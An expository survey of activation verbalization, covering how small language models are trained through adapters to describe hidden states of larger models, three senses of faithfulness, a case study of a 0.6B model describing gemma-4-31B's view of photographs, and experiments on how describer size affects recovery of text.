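# Small models that describe the hidden states of larger models, and whether the descriptions are faithful

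## What it means to describe a hidden state, and three senses of "faithful"

Activation verbalization is a technique for studying neural networks in which a researcher takes a vector from inside one model and feeds it to a language model, which describes the vector's content in words. The inner workings of a large model consist of unlabelled numbers, and a written description lets the researcher examine them without deciding in advance what to look for, as many other tools require. The model being examined is the target model (called the donor in some papers), and the model that writes the description is the describer (also called a verbalizer or decoder). The describer is usually a copy of the target, but it can also be a much smaller model. How far to believe a smaller model's descriptions depends on what we take them to describe.

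### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" a few words earlier. A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the rule for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

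$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The hidden state at a given layer and token position is the running total $h_\ell$ at that place. The online demonstration *A 0.6B model decodes a 31B model's hidden state* uses a small text model to describe the hidden state of a larger one, gemma-4-31B, after the larger model receives a photograph. Gemma-4-31B has 60 layers, and each hidden state has 5,376 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 6,000 hidden states, and someone has to choose which to describe. In a model that generates text from left to right, the state at one position can reflect only the tokens up to that position.

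The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret directly because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one property from the hidden state, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A describer produces open-ended text instead of predicting a single property chosen in advance.

### How a vector becomes input for a language model

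A language model normally starts from the embeddings of real tokens, but its first layer can process any vectors of the right length. Soft tokens are vectors that replace these embeddings and don't correspond to any real token. The adapter is a small trained network that converts the target's hidden state, a vector of $d$ numbers, into $n$ soft tokens, each as long as the describer's embeddings. Some conversion is necessary because the two models' vectors usually differ in length, and even vectors of equal length may use their coordinates differently.

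The design comes from models that answer questions about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes one of them, BLIP-2. An image encoder turns a picture into a grid of features. A small transformer, the Q-Former, uses a fixed set of learnable query vectors, for instance 32 or 64, to gather information from that grid. A linear projection then maps the resulting vectors to the dimension of the language model's embeddings, and the language model receives them as a prefix to the text. Training changes only the weights of the Q-Former and the projection, while the image encoder and the language model stay frozen.

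Replacing the image features with a hidden state gives a describer. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) builds one for text models in two stages. In the first, the describer stays frozen and only the adapter trains, until the describer can use the target's state at one position to reproduce the input text up to that position. In the second, the adapter trains further on questions such as "What was this person's profession?", together with a LoRA, a modest set of added weights that adjusts the describer while its original weights stay frozen. The describer receives the question and the soft tokens but never the source text. The default adapter has about 241 million trainable parameters, enough to learn a good deal about the training data as well as about the target.

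### Models that describe themselves, and models that explain smaller ones

The first describers needed no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copied a hidden state from one run of a model into a second run. The second run's prompt was a few "name: description" pairs followed by a placeholder for the state, and the model completed the last description. When the state for "Diana, Princess of Wales" came from the first two layers of Vicuna 13B, the model described a country in the United Kingdom; when it came from the sixth layer, the model described Diana. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used a similar method, but inserted the state as a message and asked the model to summarise or repeat it.

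*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) found such untrained patching brittle because a model's hidden states do not look like its usual input embeddings. It therefore fine-tuned a copy of the target model on questions and answers about the target's hidden states. For example, if the target's instructions were to talk like a pirate, the copy was trained to answer a question about how the assistant would speak. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) widened the training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions and the prediction of text before or after the chosen position. It trained a separate oracle for each target model.

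According to Barez and colleagues, starting from a copy of the target usually works better than starting from another model, which suggests that the target already has much of what it needs to interpret its own states. They treat this idea, the privileged access hypothesis, with caution and cite negative results as well as favourable ones.

Earlier work used larger models to explain smaller ones. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain individual neurons, single units inside a network, of the far smaller GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure: the explainer gets a stretch of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and proposes a short account of what the neuron fires on. Besides the difference in size, GPT-4 worked from text and lists of activation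 values, with no vector inserted into its own computation, and it explained one neuron's behaviour across many inputs, whereas the describers above report on a state from a single input. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the same title that these explanations describe a correlation between text and neuron, and leave out both the mechanism behind the neuron's behaviour and its downstream effects.

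In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also had larger models read the states of smaller ones. They sent states from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to Pythia 12B through learned affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). At the best pairs of layers, the most likely next token after the transfer matched the original prediction in up to about 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. Descriptions of people and things generally improved when the larger Vicuna wrote them, but not when the larger Pythia did, because the smaller Pythia was already better at this task. None of the experiments crosses model families or sends a state from a larger model to a smaller one. They show that a very simple map can carry a good deal of information between models of different sizes, and the Pythia result suggests that a larger model isn't always the better reader.

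### Why use a small describer?

One reason to use a smaller describer is that it takes less compute to train. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* compares a 4-billion-parameter describer with a 12-billion-parameter model that describes its own states. Each pass through the training data took 2.7 GPU-hours in the first stage and 11.6 in the second for the smaller model, against 7.1 and 26.5 for the larger one. Their final validation losses (prediction error on text kept out of training) differed by 0.059. Part of the saving comes from storing the target's states beforehand, so the target doesn't have to be in GPU memory while the describer trains.

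Describing hidden states also takes compute after training. In a summary of the Activation Oracles work, Anthropic notes that an oracle has to generate several tokens to answer one question, each with its own pass through the model, which takes more compute than producing the hidden state did. A describer with a fiftieth of the target's parameters can generate, very roughly, fifty tokens with the compute the target uses to process one.

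A separate describer can also serve several targets. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains the describer and its LoRA on one target, freezes both, and then trains only a new adapter for each further target, a method it calls adapter-only transfer. If the describer instead starts as a copy of its target, each new target requires training a new copy.

It also matters whether the describer is a separate model from the target, because a describer can add information that isn't in the hidden state. Suppose the target processes a text about Paris and the describer correctly mentions France. If the describer is a copy of the target, it may have read France from the hidden state, or it may have read only Paris and supplied France from its own weights. Anthropic raises a sharper version of the problem, in which a target might represent several facts about a user without ever inferring that the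 user is Irish, while an oracle trained to predict demographics makes that inference itself. A small model has less knowledge and infers less, so it can add less to the description, though even a 0.6-billion-parameter model has learned that Paris is in France and could supply that fact itself.

But a model too weak to draw the target's conclusions may also be too weak to express them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted a larger reader because the inspected model might not be expressive enough to answer certain questions about its own states. If a target distinguishes two species of warbler and the describer has never learned the difference, the adapter may pass on a distinction that the describer can't use. The describer might then say "a small bird", which is vague and harmless. It might also fluently name the wrong warbler, which would be a confabulation, a specific statement that nothing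 in the hidden state supports. Barez and colleagues note that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. A describer of any size can only approximate those concepts.

### Three claims about a description

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. An interpretation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Their example is a component that learns from written explanations to generate explanations of a model's decisions. They argue that plausibility dominates in such a system and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. A describer trained on captions or prepared answers has much the same problem, because training rewards it for producing the reference text regardless of how it does so.

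They argue that human judges cannot certify that an interpretation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the interpretation. They also reject correct labels as a standard, since an interpretation should work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a label records what the model should have concluded. Comparing a describer's text with a caption is the most natural way to score it, but this does not test faithfulness in their sense. The comparison still measures something, which needs a different name. Natural language autoencoders avoid the caption by scoring a text on how well a second model can rebuild the hidden state from it.

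At least three claims are in play when someone calls a description of a hidden state faithful. The weakest is that the description is *state-dependent*: it changes when the hidden state changes. Chen and colleagues have a version of this for each token of a description, which they call the relevancy score:

$$P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token being scored, $t_{<i}$ the tokens before it, $I$ the prompt and $h$ the inserted state. The score is how much inserting the state raises the token's probability. In the paper's example, the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the state may account only for "Mount Everest", with the rest just continuing the sentence.

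A description is *content-faithful* if it is true of the input that the target received. Captions and reference answers test this.

A description is *computation-faithful* if it names what the target uses to produce its behaviour. This is the sense closest to Jacovi and Goldberg's, and it requires a different kind of evidence, which comes from changing the named thing inside the hidden state and checking whether the target's output changes to match. Barez and colleagues explain that recovering information is not enough, because a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that a probe will find even though later layers never use them. A failed intervention is also inconclusive, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

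This distinction also came up in earlier research on neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons written by GPT-4, a far larger model. The first test checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to the proposed concept, and the second checks whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons they described showed little to no causal effect on the second.

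An invented example shows how the three claims differ. A heating company uses a language model to sort customers' emails into urgent and routine. One email, in French, reports a broken boiler in a house with a newborn baby, and it ends with an exclamation mark. The target marks it urgent. A describer receives the target's hidden state at the last token and writes: "A complaint in French about a broken boiler. There is a baby in the house." Given the state from another email, it describes that email instead. So the description is state-dependent, and it is also content-faithful. A manager who read it would assume that the target marked the email urgent because of the baby.

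Now suppose the target learned in training the crude rule that exclamation marks mean urgency. Erasing the information about the baby from the hidden state leaves the label unchanged, but erasing the information about the exclamation mark changes it to "routine". The description was accurate about the email but missed the one thing the label depended on, so it was not computation-faithful. Comparing the description with the email's text could not have revealed this.

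Either of the weaker claims can also hold alone, without the describer identifying the exclamation mark. A describer that writes "a message from a customer" every time is right about every email, but it ignores the state it receives. A describer with a badly trained adapter might produce a different false description for each email, even though what it writes depends entirely on the state.

A description can also be correct about the target's computation but false of the email. Suppose the boiler's brand name is Inferno, and the target marked the email urgent because it interpreted the name as a fire. A score based on the email's true content would penalise the description "a house fire", although anyone auditing the target would want to see it. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to scoring against correct labels applies fully here.

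All three senses are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it is unproductive to label an interpretation simply faithful or unfaithful, because every interpretation loses some information about the model and a counterexample can always be found. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. With describers, faithfulness can also vary within a sentence. In the Everest example, the name of the mountain may depend on the state while the mention of tourists does not, and an overall score for the sentence would hide that difference.

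## How a 0.6B text model was made to describe a 31B model's view of a photograph

In 2026, Burton Lancaster released a system that uses Qwen3-0.6B, a text-only model, to describe the hidden states of gemma-4-31B, a Google DeepMind model that accepts text and images, generates text, and has about fifty times as many parameters. *SRT Verbalizer v1* (Lancaster, 2026) reports that the small model can write a sentence about a photograph from a single vector inside gemma, and that searching 123,287 photographs with that sentence typically ranks the right one near the top.

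These results are self-published and come from one author. Lancaster posts the models and their documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under the name RiverRider, and keeps the project's papers in a public code repository, space-bacon's *SRT*. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The project does publish its failures and corrections. In *SRT Browser Read-Out Head (118K)*, which documents the photo collection behind the scores, Lancaster credits an outside reader, Dipankar Sarkar, with catching two errors. One was a figure from a search of 1,000 photographs that Lancaster had presented as if it applied to all 123,287. Sarkar found the errors by comparing the published numbers with each other, which doesn't show whether someone else who trained the system would get the same results.

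### From the photograph to sixteen soft tokens

Gemma first converts the photograph into a series of image tokens, which pass through its layers as words do. Lancaster takes the hidden states at layer 47 of 60 and averages them over the image positions to get one vector of 5,376 numbers, as *A 0.6B model decodes a 31B model's hidden state* explains. These hidden states come from the prefill, the stage in which Gemma processes its input before generating any text.

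The choice of layer comes from other work in the same project. *SRT-NLA Activation Verbalizer*, in which gemma describes its own states, calls layer 47 the point where gemma's image states and word states are best aligned. Lancaster doesn't report how well the small model describes vectors from other layers.

The adapter needs the raw vector with the average hidden state subtracted, because gemma's hidden states all point in nearly the same direction. The cosine measures this, and is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. RiverRider, in *gemma-4-31B-it-nf4*, compared states from the ordinary 16-bit gemma with states from a compressed 4-bit version, using 100 photographs. States from the same photograph had a cosine of 0.9986, but states from different photographs had a cosine of 0.9867, so almost everything in the vector was common to all photographs. Subtracting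 the average state removed this common part and lowered the cosine for different photographs to 0.0237, while the cosine for the same photograph was still 0.9631.

Lancaster therefore subtracts the mean state of the training photographs, $\mu$, from the vector $v$ and divides by a single number $s$, the typical distance of a training state from that mean. A network with two layers of weights then produces the soft tokens $e_1$ to $e_{16}$:

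$$x = \frac{v - \mu}{s}, \qquad [e_1, \dots, e_{16}] = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the 5,376 numbers to 2,048. GELU is a smooth function that acts on each of those separately and makes the network non-linear. $W_2$ expands the result to 16,384 numbers, which the code cuts into 16 vectors of 1,024, the length of Qwen3-0.6B's word embeddings. Counting the weights and the added constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ gives the size of the adapter:

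$$(5{,}376 \times 2{,}048 + 2{,}048) + (2{,}048 \times 16{,}384 + 16{,}384) = 44{,}582{,}912$$

Three quarters of these 44.6 million parameters belong to the second layer, whose size depends on the describer and the number of soft tokens, so changing the target hardly affects the total. Lancaster also built an adapter for Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model from a different developer. That adapter takes vectors of 5,120 numbers from the model's layer 52 and has 44.1 million parameters.

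Qwen3-0.6B receives only the 16 soft tokens, with no written request to describe a picture. It generates text by choosing the most likely token at each step. Since Qwen3-0.6B's weights are frozen, the adapter has to produce 16 vectors that lead an ordinary text model to write a caption.

The caption's exact wording is less trustworthy than its subject. RiverRider gave the describer states from the 4-bit gemma in place of the 16-bit ones, which changed the states slightly. In all eight sampled pairs of sentences, both named the same subject, but the wording was identical in only two pairs.

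### Training on human captions

Lancaster trained the adapter on 118,287 everyday photographs and 591,753 human-written captions from COCO, a standard dataset. For each photograph, the adapter converts gemma's vector into soft tokens, and the describer assigns a probability to every word of a human caption. Training adjusts the adapter to raise those probabilities. Three passes through the data took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

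That half hour almost certainly leaves out the time needed to run gemma. Lancaster's live demonstration takes about two seconds to encode a photograph. At that speed, encoding the training set would take about 66 hours, though processing photographs in batches on better hardware would shorten this a lot. Once the vectors are stored, training another adapter takes little compute.

### Scoring a sentence by searching for its photograph

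To score the describer, Lancaster gave it vectors from 5,000 photographs that it hadn't trained on and used each sentence it wrote to search all 123,287 photographs (those 5,000 plus the training set). The score was the position of the right photograph in the results. Random ranking would give a median position of about 61,644.

The collection, which Lancaster calls the gallery, stores one vector of 1,024 numbers for each photograph. To build it, Lancaster ran every photograph through Qwen3.8-27B, averaged the layer 52 states over the image positions, and applied a linear map of the kind that *Patchscopes* used between models. A text model processes each sentence, and a second linear map turns the model's states into a vector of the same length. Lancaster trained the two maps together on COCO so that a photograph and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get different ones.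 The search sorts the photographs by how similar their vectors are to the sentence's.

| Text used as the query | Median rank | Right photograph in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a Qwen3.8-27B state | 20 | 12.3% |
| Description of a gemma-4-31B state | 25 | 12.0% |
| One human caption | 39 | 10.1% |
| Description of a gemma-4-31B state, by a describer trained to stop | 46 | not reported |
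| Random ranking | about 61,644 | under 0.001% |

A median rank of 25 puts the right photograph in the top 0.02% of the gallery for half the sentences. It ranks first only 12% of the time, partly because COCO has many similar photographs and a true sentence can fit many of them. When Lancaster gave the describer another photograph's state, or the mean state, the median rank went back to roughly chance. The sentences therefore depend on the state the describer is given, and they contain enough accurate detail to distinguish the photograph from nearly all the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions are content-faithful, at least about the main objects in a scene.

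Lancaster also released a describer with a median rank of 18, but warns against comparing it with the others because its input is the same 1,024-number gallery vector that the search is meant to find.

### Why the describer outranks a human caption

Lancaster says plainly that the describer isn't a better captioner than a person, and gives two reasons for its higher score.

One is that the describer tends to list what is in the scene, while people often write about how things are arranged or what is odd about them. The gallery vectors represent well which objects a photograph contains. Across COCO's 80 object categories, they separate photographs with an object from photographs without it with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lancaster's example of a human caption is about a stop sign mounted upside down. A reader would find that detail useful, but it does little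 for the search because the gallery vectors carry little information about it.

The other reason is the length of the descriptions. The original training captions had no end-of-text marker, so the describer never learned to stop. It names more and more of the scene, then repeats its last clause until it reaches a fixed limit. Lancaster trained another version with the marker added. It wrote clean sentences of 11 to 15 tokens, and its median rank was 46, worse than the human caption's 39. So the describer loses its advantage over people when it writes a single sentence of ordinary length.

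Lancaster argues that the extra length helps because the extra words are true, and cites a run that added length differently, by training the describer on three human captions of the same photograph joined together. The describer couldn't predict which three captions to produce, so it wrote the likeliest one three times, and the median rank was 68. Lancaster abandoned this version after a third of its training. The failure shows that repetition doesn't help, but not how many of the objects in the longer descriptions are really in the photographs, since a description that names four objects correctly and invents a fifth might still do well in the search. Measuring that would require checking the objects against the photographs. It would also be fairer to let people write more, for instance by joining all five human captions into one query, since Lancaster scored only one.

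The comparison also depends on the text model that turns the sentences into vectors. In *SRT reader heads*, RiverRider kept the gallery fixed and replaced that model, Qwen3-0.6B, with several smaller ones designed for comparing sentences. With a 110-million-parameter replacement, the median rank of the same human captions improved from 36 to 24, which is about how well the descriptions of gemma's states did in the original test. Lancaster hasn't reported scores for the describer's sentences with the new text models.

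That comparison would be useful because the original search probably used Qwen3-0.6B to represent sentences the same model had written. *SRT Verbalizer v1* doesn't name the text model behind its scores, but Qwen3-0.6B is the one Lancaster trained with this gallery. A model may represent its own habitual phrasing more cleanly than a person's, which would favour the describer. That advantage couldn't explain a jump from 61,644 to 25, but it could explain part of the difference between 25 and 39.

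### A search collection built by another model

When the describer reads a state from Qwen3.8-27B, the same large model supplies both the state and the gallery, which could inflate the score. If Qwen3.8-27B mistakes a wolf for a husky, the describer might write "a husky". The search would still succeed because the gallery vector for that photograph contains the same mistake, so the false description would count as a good one.

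With gemma as the target, the states come from one model and the gallery from another, but the median rank rises only from 20 to 25. Lancaster takes this as evidence that the sentences describe the photographs, since the rank should have worsened much more if it depended on a shared representation. This is the project's most convincing control for content-faithfulness, and it is why Lancaster recommends the gemma version to anyone who wants the cleanest scientific claim.

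The two sides of the test still have much in common. The describer and both maps of the search system learned from the same COCO captions, so they all favor the kinds of details those captions mention. The two large models might also make the same mistakes. Many people would mistake that wolf for a husky, and a model that learned from their captions could learn the same error. A direct check would compare the descriptions with verified labels of what each photograph contains, without using a neural network in between.

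### Why so small a model is enough

A 0.6B model can do this partly because COCO captions are short sentences about ordinary things. In the *SRT reader heads* experiments, a text model with 33 million parameters matched the 600-million-parameter Qwen on human captions, with a median rank of 32 against Qwen's 36, and one with 23 million reached 34. Searching is easier than writing, but these results at least suggest that a small model can represent the content of a COCO caption.

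Much of the small model's success is probably due to captions being a narrow kind of text, and a related result from the same project supports this. In *SRT-NLA Activation Verbalizer*, Lancaster trained an adapter on states from general text, with gemma itself as the frozen describer. When gemma chose the most likely token at each step, its output collapsed into stock text. Yet the vector carried the information, since inserting it cut the average prediction error on the correct text from 8.70 to 4.13 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). A far larger describer therefore failed at a broader task with the same way of choosing tokens, though the two experiments differ in too many respects to show that size doesn't matter.

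The translation between the two models also seems to be simple. Lancaster tested this in *SRT-Sunstone Linear Head* by matching 1,000 new photographs with their 5,000 captions, using gemma's layer-47 states for both. Centring the states and comparing them, without any training, put a correct caption first for 28.8% of photographs, against about 0.1% by chance. Trained linear maps raised this to 66.1%. A non-linear network trained on the same data did no better at any dataset size tested.

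In that experiment gemma processed both the photographs and the captions. The gallery's search system is closer to the describer's situation because it matches the image states of Qwen3.8-27B with the text states of Qwen3-0.6B, which has never processed an image. With two linear maps, it ranked a correct caption first for 53.5% of 5,000 new photographs. In trial runs with simpler settings, making the image map non-linear lowered the rate from 42.4% to 31.5%. If a linear map can translate most of what matters, the 44.6-million-parameter adapter has little more to do, and the small describer mainly has to put the content into words. Lancaster doesn't report a describer with a linear adapter, which would have tested this directly.

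It makes sense that Gemma's image states are easy to translate into text, since Gemma is a vision-language model trained to answer questions about pictures. By layer 47, most of the network's layers have had a chance to convert the image into a form that its own text-generating layers can use. A different text model may be able to use that form for the same reason.

### Whether different models represent the world alike

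A more ambitious explanation is that neural networks come to represent the world in the same way even when they learn from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and expected the resemblance to grow as models get larger. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) gives the version for pictures: if a vision model represents two pictures similarly, a language model will represent their captions similarly. On this account, the same items are neighbours in both models, even if the numbers in the vectors are completely different. Jha and colleagues (2025) took the idea further by translating text vectors from one model's space to another's without any matched examples to learn from.

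If the hypothesis is right, a small text model already organises its concepts much as a large vision-language model does, and an adapter only has to align the two. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues had tested nearly the same idea in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They connected a frozen image model to GPT-J, a frozen text model with 6 billion parameters, through a single linear layer trained on captions. They reasoned that such a simple connection could work only if the two models already structured their concepts similarly.

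The three image models were trained with different amounts of language: CLIP with full captions, an NF-ResNet with category names, and BEIT with pictures alone. With CLIP and the NF-ResNet, GPT-J described images about as well as systems that also retrained the image model or the text model. BEIT's vectors conveyed general visual properties, such as whether an animal was large or small, but GPT-J had trouble using them to distinguish a hippo from an elephant. So image models and text models do seem to share some structure, but much of the specific detail in a caption carried over well only when the image model had been trained with language, as gemma has.

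Several papers from 2026 question the hypothesis. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) objects that the original evidence came from small collections in which each picture had exactly one caption. With more neighbours to choose from, a vision model given a picture of a car may retrieve another car in the same pose, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible, but one is based on pose and the other on make. The paper also finds that the reported trend, in which stronger language models match vision models more closely, weakens for more recent models.

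*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises a statistical objection. As summarised in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the argument is that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, so part of the measured agreement may be an artefact of size. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues go further and argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that a rotation approximately aligns language and vision representations.

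Lancaster's linear maps are compatible with Gideoni and colleagues' result, though they may look like a counterexample. A map can find the right photograph while losing a great deal of information, because it only has to make that photograph more similar to the sentence than the others are. Lancaster's search does lose a great deal, including the arrangement of objects, which the human captions described. And because gemma and Qwen3.8-27B both learned to connect images with text, their success is weak evidence about models that learned from pictures or text alone. The small describer needs only enough common structure for objects and simple scenes, and half a million captions from which to learn the translation, so it can work even if the strong form of the hypothesis is false.

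Lancaster's cross-model control is convincing to the extent that gemma and Qwen3.8-27B are independent. If the hypothesis is right and large models converge on one way of representing photographs, a gallery built by another model is a less independent check than it appears.

### Earlier captioners, and what the training rewards

Lancaster's design resembles that of earlier image captioners. ClipCap, which Mokady and colleagues introduced in 2021, converted CLIP's single vector for a picture into a short run of soft tokens for the language model GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues then reduced the connection to one linear layer. Lancaster follows much the same procedure, including the use of human captions, but takes the vector from the middle of a 31-billion-parameter model.

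These older systems make it unclear how much the 31-billion-parameter model contributes. If a vector from an image encoder is enough to produce a good caption, gemma's first 47 layers might add little to what the describer uses. Lancaster could test this by training the same adapter on the output of gemma's image encoder, before the language layers have processed it, but reports no such baseline. One result from the project suggests that depth may matter less than expected. In *A 344 KB linear probe on frozen features*, RiverRider trained a simple classifier to identify findings in chest X-rays from gemma's states. Its score stayed between 0.7600 and 0.7605 whether the states came from 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the model. X-rays are very different from COCO photographs, so this result can't replace the missing baseline and only makes it more important.

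In the nearest independent work, Microsoft's *Latent-Lens*, Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026) passed hidden states from a frozen vision-language model to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text-only model about the same size as Lancaster's describer. It isn't a replication, because their usual vision-language model, SmolVLM, has only 256 million parameters, and they gave Qwen a small LoRA as well as an adapter. They also took the states after SmolVLM had processed both an image and a question about it, and trained Qwen to answer the question.

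On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, Qwen answered 81.0% correctly from SmolVLM's states, while SmolVLM itself answered only 58.6% correctly. With the same LoRA but no visual information, Qwen scored 42.4% by exploiting patterns in the questions and answers. Some of Qwen's lead over SmolVLM may come from practice, since Qwen had trained on CLEVR questions and SmolVLM had not. Even so, Qwen used SmolVLM's states to correctly answer many questions that SmolVLM got wrong, so Qwen's answers were not a reliable report of what SmolVLM had concluded.

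The same problem applies to Lancaster's describer, which was trained on human captions of the photographs. Gemma's captions and answers played no part in the training or the scoring. Suppose Gemma would tell a user that the wolf was a husky, but its layer-47 state still holds some trace of the difference. Training rewards the adapter for finding that trace and the describer for writing "a wolf", as the human caption does. As the describer gets better at this, its sentence reveals less about Gemma's mistake.

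Training on captions also limits what the describer learns to mention. Gemma's state might contain the wording of a sign or a guess about the photograph's location. If COCO captions rarely include such details, the describer gets little training in expressing them, and their absence from a description is no evidence that Gemma failed to represent them.

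## Small describers for larger text models, and how much their size matters

Lancaster's project used one size of describer, so it can't show how much a larger one would have helped. Experiments with text allow that comparison. In three papers, Haiyan Zhao, Zirui He and colleagues trained describers with 0.6 billion to 24 billion parameters on the hidden states of models with up to 34 billion. Scoring is also simpler with text, because the target's input is already in words and a grader can compare it directly with the description.

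### Recovering a passage from one vector

Lancaster averaged states over many positions, but the text experiments use only the state at the last token of a passage. Attention can gather information from every earlier token into this state, but the target uses it to predict the next token, which doesn't necessarily require a full copy of the earlier text.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a passage a describer can recover from a single hidden state. They ran 16-token snippets of Wikipedia through a target model and kept the last-token state from layer 10. An adapter turned this state into soft tokens, and a frozen language model generated a reconstruction of the snippet from them. Training on 640,000 snippets took about seven hours on two GPUs. On 1,000 new snippets, the describers recovered roughly half of the words. They did better on subject matter. GPT-4.1-mini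 rated how well each reconstruction matched the snippet's topic, and the average ratings ranged from 0.78 to 0.91 out of 1.

The describer's size made almost no difference here. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B both recovered 52% of the words from the states of Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, and they scored 0.74 and 0.76 for recovering names and other entities. But 3 to 8 billion parameters is a narrow range, and repeating a 16-token snippet is easy for a language model.

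### Answering questions about an unseen passage

The describer in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) has a harder task because it must answer questions about a passage it is not given. Skipping UAV's first training stage, in which the adapter learns to reproduce the passage, made the answers worse.

By default, the target is Llama-3.1-8B and the describer is Qwen3-4B. A linear map expands the target's layer-27 state, which has 4,096 numbers, into eight vectors as long as the describer's word embeddings. Sixty-four learned query vectors then attend to those eight through two attention layers, producing 64 soft tokens. Passages are at most 64 tokens long, so there is at least one soft token for each token in a passage. Fewer may be enough, since among simpler adapters the version with 8 soft tokens did about as well as the one with 64, and the one with 128 did worse.

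The passages come from Wikipedia, news reports, scientific abstracts, film reviews, tweets and requests to chatbots. Another model, Qwen3-14B, wrote questions and reference answers for each passage, about 950,000 pairs in total. For example, one passage begins "Handle with Care is a 1985 Australian television film directed by Paul Cox", and the question is "Who directed this work?" Questions about Wikipedia passages leave out the subject's name so that the describer can't answer from what it already knows about a famous film.

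### Describers from 0.6B to 14B

The most direct evidence on describer size comes from a UAV experiment in which four Qwen3 models each described the same layer-27 states of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Describer | Validation loss (lower is better) | Word overlap (F1) | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.9172 | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6388 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.5634 | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.368 |
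| Qwen3-14B | 1.5050 | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.388 |

The last three columns compare the describer's answers with the reference answers. BERTScore uses a neural network to compare meanings. ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$. The score combines the two:

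$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One question asked which part of Osaka a place was in. The reference was "Nishinari-ku" and the answer was "the Kita-ku district". When split at the hyphens, they share only "ku", which means "ward". So $P$ is 1/4, $R$ is 1/2, and the wrong answer scores 1/3. A correct answer in different words can score 0. These averages are therefore useful for comparing describers but are a poor measure of how many answers were right.

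Larger describers generally did better. The 8B model beat the 4B model on every measure except BERTScore, where it scored 0.001 lower. (According to the paper's text, the 8B model did worse than the 4B model on every measure of the generated answers, but the table contradicts this.) The improvement is modest for the increase in size, though. The 0.6B model has about 4% of the 14B model's parameters but reached 81% of its ROUGE-L score.

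The validation loss fell more clearly, from 1.92 to 1.51. On average, that is equivalent to going from 6.8 equally likely choices for the next token to 4.5. Repeating one UAV training run with five random seeds changed the loss by only about 0.001, so chance can't explain the drop. But part of it may have nothing to do with the hidden state, because a larger language model is better at predicting how a sentence will end, whatever the sentence is about.

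The adapter also grows with the describer, because its internal vectors are as long as the describer's embeddings. For embeddings of length $d$, UAV's design has about this many adapter parameters:

$$(4{,}096 \times 8)\,d + 24\,d^2$$

This gives 241 million adapter parameters for Qwen3-4B, which matches the published figure. It gives only about 59 million for the 0.6B model and nearly 800 million for the 14B model, so the larger describers in the table also have larger adapters. The difference in adapter size probably matters less than it seems, because deepening the adapter from 163 million to 399 million parameters while keeping the describer fixed barely changed the loss.

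How much a larger describer helps also depends on the question. Scores on classification questions, such as whether a review is favourable, stayed fairly stable across sizes, while scores on questions about specific facts improved much more with a larger describer. A small describer can therefore identify the general character of a text almost as accurately as a large one.

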